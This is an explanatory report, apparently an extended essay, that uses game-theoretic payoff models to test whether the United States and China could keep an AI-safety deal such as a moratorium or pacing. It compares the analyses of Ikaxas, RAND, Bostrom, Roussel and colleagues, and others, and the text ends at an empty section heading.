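# Can the United States and China cooperate on AI safety? A game-theoretic test of what AI company leaders have said

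## The question, and the game theory it needs

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries are trying to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, and several heads of the leading Western companies say that such a system could escape human control. If they are right, a slowdown might make both countries safer. But each country has reason to fear what the other would do with a decisive lead, so every proposal for a joint slowdown meets the same objection, that one side would cheat, or would expect the other to cheat, and the deal would fail. One way to test that objection is with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

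### The dispute

People who think a deal is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have used the same description. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled a report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can). In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) began with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and found that the two would end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

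Two blunter statements of the view appear near the start of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026 under the name Ikaxas. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) looked extremely unstable, because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, while people who fear superintelligence see building one and using it as the same act. He added that if a rival builds one in secret and manages to control it, nobody can retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only for people who put the chance of disaster "well north of 50%".

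Ikaxas thinks both writers have the wrong game in mind. If racing brings a large enough risk of losing control of its own AI, a side may prefer to hold back if the other side does too. Grace (2026) had similarly argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer. Ikaxas applies this point to the heads of the Western AI companies. Most of them treat loss of control as a real danger, so their own beliefs imply that cooperation with China should be game-theoretically possible.

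Here, a deal is "possible", or "feasible", in the game-theoretic sense if there is an equilibrium in which both sides keep it, so that neither would gain by breaking it as long as the other kept it. Ikaxas explicitly sets aside politics, personalities and the relationship between the parties. Two governments may never sign a feasible deal, because they distrust each other or because their voters would punish them for it. The claim that a deal is feasible is therefore much weaker than the claim that cooperation is likely, and someone can accept it while expecting no agreement. Feasibility still matters because, if no such equilibrium exists, goodwill will not be enough, and the sides will need some way of changing the incentives, such as a punishment for cheating.

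### Choices, payoffs and equilibrium

In the simplest model, two sides each choose to race or hold back, which gives four possible outcomes. A payoff is a number showing how good a side judges an outcome to be for itself. Only the order of a side's payoffs matters when it knows what the other will do, but their size also matters when it has to guess.

Ikaxas labels one side's payoffs with four letters from the standard literature. T ("temptation") is what a side gets by racing while the other holds back. R ("reward") is what it gets if both hold back, and P ("punishment") is what it gets if both race. S (the "sucker's payoff") is what it gets by holding back while the other races. In the grid below and those that follow, the first entry in each cell is the payoff to the side that picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the side that picks the column.

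| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R, R | S, T |
| Race | T, S | P, P |

A best reply is the choice that gives a side the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. A side finds its best reply by comparing T with R if the other side holds back, and P with S if the other side races. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for either side, and a game can have more than one.

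### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock

Ikaxas uses the example of nuclear weapons to explain the difference between two of these games. The first game is the decision whether to build them. Suppose that an arsenal costs 1, and that a country with an arsenal can take 2 from a rival without one. A country that builds alone ends up with 2 − 1 = 1, and its rival with −2. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each ends up with −1.

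| | Other side does not build | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Build | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Against a rival that does not build, building earns 1 instead of 0. Against a rival that builds, it earns −1 instead of −2. Building is the best reply both times, so the only equilibrium is the one in which both build and both end up with −1, although 0 each was available. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its payoffs run T > R > P > S. Trust does not help. A country that was completely certain of its rival's good faith would still gain 1 by breaking its promise. (That holds for a game that the two sides play once. Repetition can change the incentives.)

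Now suppose that both countries have their weapons and must decide whether to fire. Each can retaliate after an attack, but a first strike destroys part of the other side's capacity to do so. Ikaxas chose payoffs of −2 for a country that fires first and suffers the weakened retaliation, −5 for the country that held its fire, and −4 for each if both fire.

| | Other side holds fire | Other side fires |
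|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| Fire | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Each country now does best by matching its rival, holding fire if the rival holds fire (for a payoff of 0 rather than −2) and firing if the rival fires (−4 rather than −5). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which neither country fires and one in which both do, and both countries prefer the first. In letters, R > T, P > S and R > P.

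Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the others do, and the rabbit otherwise. Babic and Wong (2026) retell the parable in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* and think that global AI competition has the same structure. However, their stag consists of trade and the avoidance of dangerous misunderstandings, and they don't assign payoffs to it. Cooperation would bring gains in a prisoner's dilemma too, so to show that the game is a stag hunt, one has to show that a side would choose not to race even when it could race unopposed.

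The two nuclear games differ only in how T compares with R. In both, P beats S, so a country that expects its rival to go ahead does better by going ahead too. Ash may be right that a country that holds back is lost if its rival secretly builds and controls a superintelligence. That would make S terrible, but the two countries could still be in either game. Aschenbrenner worries about both the incentive to break out of a deal and the fear that others will do so. A prisoner's dilemma requires that incentive, but in a stag hunt fear alone can wreck the deal, which is why Ikaxas calls verification and assurance the hard part even when the game is favourable.

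A country that races alone to superintelligence does not face a retaliatory missile strike. Ikaxas's reply to Ash is that the country may lose control of its own AI, and that this risk can deter it as retaliation would. Racing alone is then worse than joint restraint if the chance of losing control is above a threshold, which depends on how bad that loss would be compared with the value of winning.

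In a deadlock, a side does not want a deal at all, because it prefers a race between both sides to restraint by both (P > R). The nuclear example becomes a deadlock if we assume, as the essay does not, that each arsenal is worth 2 to its owner whatever the rival does, perhaps because it deters a third country. A side then earns 3 if it builds alone, and each side earns 1 if both build.

| | Other side does not build | Other side builds |
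|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0, 0 | −2, 3 |
| Build | 3, −2 | 1, 1 |

In a deadlock, both sides build, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but each prefers this outcome to mutual restraint. Ikaxas mentions two ways the AI race could become a deadlock when the chance of losing control is very low. The benefit from winning might be greater than the harm from losing, or one side might expect to win. In the second case, the race can be a deadlock for that side but not for its rival. An American government confident of finishing first could therefore refuse a deal that China wanted, so the size of the American lead matters.

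### The players, and what they might agree on

The two players in these grids stand for the governments of the United States and China, but companies build the AI. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For China, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists large technology firms (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Companies under the same government also race one another. Treating each country as a single player leaves out two problems. A deal between the governments would have to bind all of these companies, and a company head's view of the risk affects a deal only to the extent that it reaches the people who could sign it.

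"Cooperation" can also mean different things. In its least demanding form, the governments could alert each other when an AI system causes a dangerous incident. A more demanding form is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The most demanding is a moratorium, an agreement not to build AI above a stated level of capability until it is judged safe. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (September 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, sketches a path that starts with voluntary pledges between companies and independent evaluation and ends with binding rules and an international enforcement body. As a precedent, he cites the November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The two governments have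 since announced talks on AI risks.

The payoffs depend on which of these the two countries are considering. Sharing an incident alert barely weakens a country's position in the race, whereas joining a moratorium means giving up the prize for as long as the agreement lasts. Ikaxas's argument concerns an agreement not to build superintelligence. It does not necessarily apply to a partial slowdown, in which both sides keep developing AI and one of them stays ahead.

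### The American lead in figures

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the most recent count of computing power. Epoch, a research institute that tracks the industry, used customs records and production data to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. China's share includes the chips it makes itself. Miailhe and other commentators often cite shares of 75% and 15%, which match an older Epoch AI count of AI chip clusters as of May 2025.

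China's share is lower when computing power is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Smuggling makes every figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's computing power through 2025, but the plausible range is wide.

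Some sources also cite a ratio of sixteen to one, which 80,000 Hours applies to the two countries as wholes. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026), the ratio is an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, and compares the computing power of the top American AI companies with that of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's shares are therefore the better guide to national totals.

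The gap between the best models is narrower than the gap in chips. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. ChinaTalk's December estimate is six to seven months by release date. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

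*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (Business Times, 2026), however, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis from October in which the best Chinese model trailed by only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure compares scores on a single set of tests, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A small difference in score can still take many months to close, and other tests show larger differences. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading American model scored 65 in late November on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the leading Chinese model 47. Six to nine months seems a fair working figure for the gap.

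But governments act on the gap they think exists. Qian found in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026) that the idea of China catching up persists in American debate despite the test results, and that people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down could not say how big a lead they needed.

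## When the AI race stops being a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose for now that the United States and China are equally likely to build superintelligence first. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Ikaxas uses the chance of disaster and the value of each possible outcome to work out when a country would rather stop than race unopposed.

### The payoffs

W is what a side gains if it wins the race and controls its AI, and L is what it loses if its rival wins and controls its AI. D is what each side loses if the winner fails to control its AI, and q is the probability of that failure. Ikaxas assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building one, so only the winner's control over its AI matters.

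If neither side builds, nothing happens, so R = 0. A side that builds alone keeps control with probability 1 − q and gains W. Otherwise it loses D:

T = (1 − q)W − qD

A side that holds back while the other builds faces the same chance of disaster, and if the rival keeps control it loses L:

S = −(1 − q)L − qD

If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. When the winner keeps control, a side gains W half the time and loses L the other half, which averages (W − L)/2:

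P = (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD

This example uses W = 10, L = 10 and D = 90, though only the ratios matter. Both ratios follow Ikaxas, who assumes that the winner takes from the loser whatever it gains, so L equals W. Ikaxas considers setting D at nine times W fairly conservative, since losing control of AI would end human control of the future and probably kill everyone.

### The threshold

Start with a rival that is racing. Subtracting S from P gives the advantage of joining in:

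P − S = (1 − q)(W + L)/2

This is positive whenever q is below 1, so a country whose rival is racing always does better by racing too. The term qD drops out because the rival's project exposes both sides to the same danger whether or not the country joins in. Joining the race affects only which side wins in the case where the winner keeps control.

Against a rival that holds back, racing pays only if T is greater than R, which means that (1 − q)W must be greater than qD. Solving for q gives the threshold:

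q* = W / (W + D)

In the example q* is 10/100, or 10%. Below it a country would race even against a rival that had stopped, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At q = 5% the payoffs are:

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| Race | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Both sides race and end up with −4.5, although they could have had 0. At q = 20% the game is a stag hunt:

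| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| Race | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A country that broke a moratorium would now see its payoff fall from 0 to −10. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, because racing would give it −18 and holding back would give it −26.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when the chance of catastrophe is high, because the whole world shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, making it rational to ignore the risk. This is correct for a country whose rival is already racing, which is why qD dropped out of P − S. But a country that races after its rival has stopped creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. In the example, racing alone is worth −40 at a 50% chance of losing control, and sharing the danger with the rest of the world does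 not reduce the country's own loss.

Ikaxas compares this with a fear during the making of the atomic bomb that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. The scientists calculated before the test that the probability was small. If it had been large enough, no country would have wanted to test a bomb, even if no other country had one.

Racing between companies and governments doesn't show which game they are in, because both sides racing is an equilibrium in both grids. Grace makes a related point by describing chess champions who play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The fact that they are playing chess doesn't make chess the way to win. She also describes cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

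The formulas use the same chance of losing control, q, whether one side races or both do, but a country with no competitor could take more time over safety. Suppose this cut its risk from 20% to 8%. Racing alone would then be worth 9.2 − 7.2 = 2, and joint restraint would no longer be an equilibrium. (A country would also do better to let a careful rival win, for a payoff of −16.4, than to race it at 20% risk, for −18.) The threshold should therefore use the risk to a country that builds unopposed. If hurry adds to the danger, estimates made with the present race in mind will be too high for this purpose.

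### Ash's "well north of 50%"

The threshold depends only on how bad losing control is compared with how good winning is. With W fixed at 10:

| D | D compared with W | q* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | a quarter as large | 80% |
| 10 | equal | 50% |
| 90 | 9 times as large | 10% |
| 990 | 99 times as large | 1% |

Ikaxas finds even the last row plausible. Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence needs a chance of doom "well north of 50%" belongs near the top of the table. A threshold of 80% requires believing that the harm from losing control of a superintelligence would be only a quarter as large as the benefit of winning. Ash says he is about as far from a believer in AI safety as anyone can be and is adopting the safety advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument. But those assumptions include human extinction, and few people who think extinction is possible would consider it less bad than finishing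 second.

Ash's argument rests on the horror of losing to a rival's secret project, which the model represents as L. L appears in S and P, the two outcomes in which the rival races, but not in T and R, in which the rival holds back. Because q* comes from comparing T with R, it doesn't depend on L. It also doesn't depend on the chance of finishing first, which appears only in P.

In an extreme case, q stays at 20% but L rises from 10 to 1,000, which makes defeat by a rival about eleven times as bad as extinction. S falls from −26 to −818 and P from −18 to −414, but T stays at −10 and R at 0. Because R is still higher than T, a country that knew its rival had stopped would stop too.

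But with L at 1,000, trusting a cheat is far more harmful than with L at 10, so a side must be surer that the other is complying before it holds back. Ash's secret project illustrates this problem well, but the problem is a lack of information, which inspection can reduce.

### How much is winning worth?

Ikaxas's conclusion depends so heavily on the ratio of W to D that people who doubt it can dispute the ratio. Some writers would assign W a smaller value, which helps the case for a deal. A Lawfare article argues that nuclear deterrence, not AGI, is still the most important element of the AGI race. If the loser keeps a nuclear arsenal that the winner cannot disarm, the winner does not take all. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the case for racing overestimates the private benefits of winning and underestimates the risks. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel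 and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China isn't worth running. In the example, halving W to 5 would lower q* from 10% to about 5%.

A reader who commented on Ikaxas's essay argued that the threshold could be higher, because doom "just kills everyone", whereas the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe for its own values. W might then be as large as D or larger, which would put the threshold at 50% or more, as Ash thought. The reader doubted that this matters in practice, because people in power don't make decisions by adding up utility across the cosmos. That seems right for governments, since one that cares mainly about its country's survival and power already has most of what it cares about and would lose all of it in a disaster.

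The reader's second point is harder to dismiss. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so a fast race could give an individual leader a very long life instead of a normal one. Ikaxas replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be. The reader answered that officials will start thinking about it at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, because both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

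Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how far this reasoning can go. He considers only people alive today and supposes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought everyone's risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

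Ikaxas's formula gives the same answer if we measure W and D in years of life. Winning adds 1,360 years to the 40 that people already have, and disaster takes away those 40, so q* = 1,360/1,400, or 97%. The two writers differ only over the ratio of W to D, which is at most 1/9 for Ikaxas and 34 in Bostrom's simplest case. For an old leader with only ten years left to lose, the threshold would be above 99%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk than the few percent that might be rational for humanity as a whole.

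These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years, Bostrom's formula would give a threshold of 33%. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, though someone who valued every additional year equally would be roughly indifferent to it. People usually care less about the distant future, too. Applying one of Bostrom's discount rates, 3% a year, to his choice between superintelligence now and never lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44% (own calculation). That is still far above 10%, so a leader who thought mainly about his own lifespan could well face a prisoner's dilemma at a level of risk that would create a stag hunt for his country.

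But most proposed moratoriums are temporary. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, he finds that some delay is often best even for people who want to live to see the results. The best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety work progresses slowly. His argument therefore counts heavily against a permanent ban but much less against a deal that lasts a few years.

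Losing may also be less bad than the example assumes. The reader who brought up life extension pointed out that a victorious rival would probably not wipe out the losing side and may share many of its values, and Ikaxas agreed that this would affect L. If losing is less bad than winning is good, q* stays the same, but at low levels of risk the game becomes a deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to a moratorium. If L were 0, with W and D unchanged, the deadlock would occur when q was below about 5%. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma between 5% and 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%.

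### What happens if nobody builds

Ikaxas sets R, the payoff if both sides stop, at 0 because "nothing happens." Bostrom objects to the idea of a risk-free baseline. He argues that without superintelligence, 170,000 people still die every day, and humanity remains exposed to other dangers, which new technologies may increase. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a risky operation but would still be ill without it.

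If R can take any value, the threshold becomes (W − R)/(W + D). If a side values stopping at −5, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 15%. A moratorium can also have a positive value, since it preserves the chance to build the same technology later and more safely. If that chance is worth 5, the threshold falls to 5%. The assumption about R therefore matters, but only a very pessimistic view of stopping would raise the threshold to Ash's 50%. R would have to be −40, nearly half as bad as losing control.

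### If the loser's AI is dangerous too

The model's weakest assumption is that the first superintelligence can stop all later ones. If that is false, a country that loses the race might still build an AI it can't control and cause the disaster that the winner avoided. Two countries racing would then be more dangerous than one, and qD would no longer cancel out when a country compares joining the race with staying out.

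*Claim*, a short forum post, compares this to the difference between flipping one coin and flipping two. Both sides racing is always an equilibrium with one coin, but only under certain conditions with two, although the post relies on software for the algebra, which its author did not check carefully. Ikaxas says much the same in reply to a comment. If a loser's AI can cause doom, the race becomes a harmony game in the upper part of the range of q, meaning that each side prefers to hold back whatever the other does.

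Suppose in the example that each project has its own 20% chance of going out of control, and that either failure is enough for disaster (own calculation). If both sides race, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, and each side has an expected payoff of −32.4. A side that holds back while the other races expects −26, so holding back is better even against a racer. With W = L, this is true whenever the risk q is above L/D, which is 11% here. The game is a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and 11%. At any higher risk, each side does better by holding back whatever the other does, so neither needs assurance about the other.

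That would be very good news for a deal, but it assumes that a superintelligence under human control could do nothing to stop an uncontrolled one that comes later. If the controlled one has an even chance of preventing the second disaster, the harmony game begins at a q of about 22%, and at 20% the countries are still in a stag hunt. If it fails less than about 11% of the time, the harmony game disappears, as in the original model. L also matters again, because the more a country fears defeat, the higher the risk at which it would still join a race the other side has started.

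### Slowing down instead of stopping

Few governments or companies are proposing to stop altogether, but Ikaxas does not model pacing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also leave this middle course out of their formal model, and expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances. But the same four payoffs can give a first answer (own calculation).

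Let q be the chance of losing control at full speed, as before, and q' the lower chance if both sides pace. Both sides still have an even chance of winning. With W = L, the gains and losses from the race average out, and each side expects −q'D. Suppose also that a side which returns to full speed while the other paces is certain to win. It then gets T, the same payoff as before. Pacing is an equilibrium if −q'D is greater than (1 − q)W − qD, or:

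(q − q')D > (1 − q)W

The left-hand side of the condition is the harm a player avoids by keeping to the slower pace, and the right-hand side is the prize it gives up. If pacing removed the risk completely, q' would be 0 and the condition would be the same as the one for a moratorium. Any remaining risk makes the condition harder to meet.

Suppose that the risk at full speed is 20%. One agreement cuts it to 5%, and a weaker one cuts it to 12%.

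| One side's payoff | Pacing cuts the risk to 5% | Pacing cuts the risk to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Race while the other paces | −10 | −10 |
| Both pace | −4.5 | −10.8 |
| Both race | −18 | −18 |
| Pace while the other races | −26 | −26 |

The first agreement passes because the harm avoided, 0.15 × 90 = 13.5, exceeds the prize given up, 0.8 × 10 = 8. The weaker one fails because it avoids only 0.08 × 90 = 7.2 of harm, which is less than 8. Both sides would much prefer the weaker agreement to a race (−10.8 against −18), but each would do slightly better by breaking it. A slowdown that does too little for safety can therefore turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, at a level of risk where a complete stop would have been stable.

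In the example, pacing has to cut a 20% risk of disaster to below about 11%. If the risk starts at 12%, pacing has to cut it to about 2%, because at 12% racing alone is barely worse than a complete stop, so a side has little reason to accept any remaining danger. If the risk starts at 50%, a cut to just under 44% is enough. The agreement would then be stable, but it would still leave a more than 40% chance of disaster.

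The fear of losing matters again under pacing, because one side still wins. If L is 30 instead of 10, the expected result of pacing at 5% risk falls from −4.5 to −14, which is worse than the −10 from racing alone, and the stronger agreement fails too. A government that shares Ash's view of defeat could therefore have good reason to keep a moratorium but break a slowdown. An agreement to share the benefits of AI would help, since it would reduce both the prize for winning and the loss from coming second.

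The assumption that a cheater always wins probably makes pacing look worse than it is. A rival that noticed the cheating might speed up again, or finish first anyway. If the cheater won three times out of four, and the other side otherwise won at the slower pace, racing alone would be worth −12.4 instead of −10, and even the weaker agreement would hold.

How much a slowdown would reduce the risk is an empirical question, and its timing may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after the first systems capable of AGI exist, when researchers can test those systems instead of their predecessors. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fairly rapid progress and then diminishing returns. If he is right, a short pause at that stage could reduce q more than a much longer slowdown beforehand. But that is also when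 a country that broke the agreement would need the least time to win.

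## What more detailed models of the race find

Most published models support Ikaxas's conclusion that a large enough danger turns the race into a game in which both sides would keep a deal. They differ on how large the danger has to be and on whether a country should hold back even when its rival races. A few assumptions account for most of these differences.

### The first models

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be. More care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. That chance generally rises with the number of teams and with the hostility between them. It also rises when teams know a lot about their rivals' progress, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners.

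However, Roussel and colleagues point out that disaster in this model is never worse than the worst possible defeat. Making the two equally bad in the running example would raise the threshold q* from 10% to 50%, so it isn't surprising that these teams take large risks.

Han and colleagues (2019) used an evolutionary model, in which developers copy the strategies of more successful rivals. Developers who ignored safety took over when the prize was close, but those who stayed careful as long as others did could compete when it was far away. In later work, which Abraham and colleagues cite, Han's group studied whether rewards and sanctions between developers could promote cooperation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) added the possibility of learning. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race to use a risky technology in which waiting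 lets a country learn more, so delay has some value even to a country that wants to win.

### Two arguments for a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argued that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, but think this makes racing more dangerous. A country that expects to lose everything if its rival finishes first has a reason to attack before that happens, so racing risks war as well as harm from the racer's own AI.

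A rival could act before a country gains control of a superintelligence, which partly answers Ash's objection that nobody can retaliate afterward. This possibility also makes a deal feasible at a lower risk of losing control. At a 5% risk, racing alone is worth 5 in the running example, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone could also start a war as bad as losing control, a chance of just over 5% would be enough to make it worse than joint restraint (own calculation). But the rival has to discover the project in time and be willing to fight over it.

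*Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and revises the payoffs three times. The table shows them for one side.

| One side's payoff | Racing view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race while the other holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
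| Hold back while the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects several dangers that the paper treats as largely independent, including AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and preventive war. Solving the technical problem of control would remove only the danger of AI takeover. The second revision reflects doubts about whether the winner would dominate. Very advanced AI might defeat a country with only today's systems but not one that is a single step behind. A rival might also steal the leading model, since AI companies' security is, according to the paper, too weak to stop a determined state. The third revision adds the benefits of joint safety research, common rules and a lower risk of military escalation.

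Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers to show a ranking, so only their order matters. The first revision leaves that order unchanged. The second produces a tie between racing alone and joint restraint, and only the third produces a stag hunt. In the model, the stag hunt therefore depends on cooperation having benefits of its own, which a sceptic could deny.

The argument is stronger than the matrices show, because the risks should also have reduced the payoff for racing alone, as they do in Ikaxas's model. If the first revision had taken 2 points off that payoff, the game would already have been a stag hunt.

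The paper doesn't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. It argues instead that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. That is plausible, but it describes a game in which one side moves and the other reacts. In a grid like the one above, both sides choose at once, so neither can influence the other's choice.

### RAND's condition

Abraham and colleagues at RAND replaced assigned numbers with a formula. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them builds AGI and gets a benefit, A. The other gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is between zero and a half. If either country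 accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which stands for misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control.

Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the value of that improvement is greater than the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the harm is greater, the game is a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game. So despite its title, RAND's report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* finds a prisoner's dilemma only below a certain level of danger.

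This model is about pacing, not a moratorium, because somebody builds AGI whatever the countries choose. A deal is easier to keep when cutting corners adds little speed. In the running example, the difference between winning and losing is 20. If the slower country has a one in ten chance of finishing first, accelerating raises the faster country's chance from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.4 × 20 = 8. With losing control set at 90, the deal holds only if the accelerated pace adds at least about 9 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the slower country has a one in four chance, accelerating gains only 5, and about 6 points are enough (own calculations).

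A country always does better by accelerating if its rival is already accelerating, because c then has no effect on its decision, just as the risk of disaster has none in Ikaxas's model.

In a second version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn money from lesser AI systems until it does. Let p be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. C is what a country earns in that round if both keep to the baseline, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, joint restraint is an equilibrium when:

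((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because earnings before it arrives then matter more. But that helps only if restraint earns more than acceleration, and the opposite seems more likely when customers pay for the most capable model. Suppose that accelerating brings a gain of 8, as above, but also a loss of 12. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, the deal survives as long as accelerating earns less than 1 extra per round. At a 10% chance, it survives only if the extra is below about 0.4 (own calculation). Ordinary commercial pressure could therefore break a deal that looks safe when we consider only the final prize.

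### Pausing against a rival that races

Roussel and colleagues go further than RAND, finding that if disaster is bad enough, a country should pause even when its rival races. Their model has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has no such risk. If both pause, one of them still wins eventually, so "pausing" here means waiting until the technology is safe.

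A controlled victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, defeat is worth 0, and disaster costs C. Take two equally capable states. In one of the paper's settings, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its best reply to a pausing rival is then to pause if:

C > (1 − 0.5/0.82)/0.15 − 1 ≈ 1.6

The fraction 0.5/0.82 is the share of its chance of winning that the state keeps by pausing, and 0.15 is the risk it avoids. A similar formula gives the threshold, here about 8.9, above which pausing is also the best reply to a rival that races. The calculations here and in the next three paragraphs are this report's own, using the paper's formulas.

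When C is below 1.6, both sides race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which it calls Trust. Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does, which it calls Safe Harmony. The running example falls in the middle range. Winning is worth 10 and losing −10, a gap of 20, and disaster is 80 worse than losing, so C is 80 ÷ 20, or 4.

That result depends on how much speed a racer gains. In another of the paper's settings, racing alone raises the chance of winning only to 68%. The two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, and at C = 4 each side would pause whatever the other did. Roussel and colleagues describe the settings as differing in uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, more uncertainty also makes cutting corners less useful, as a higher x does in RAND's model.

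The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one side is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. In the first setting, it pauses even against a racing laggard once C exceeds about 1.4, because it still has a good chance of winning safely. The laggard joins the pause only if C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, so the frontrunner's willingness to pause isn't enough for a deal.

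The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. But their motives don't affect whether the formulas are correct, and the paper acknowledges that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". Its claim that this room is growing rests on polls, open letters and government summits between 2023 and 2025. These show rising concern about AI, but they don't show how a government weighs an AI disaster against losing the race.

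### Why RAND and the moratorium paper disagree

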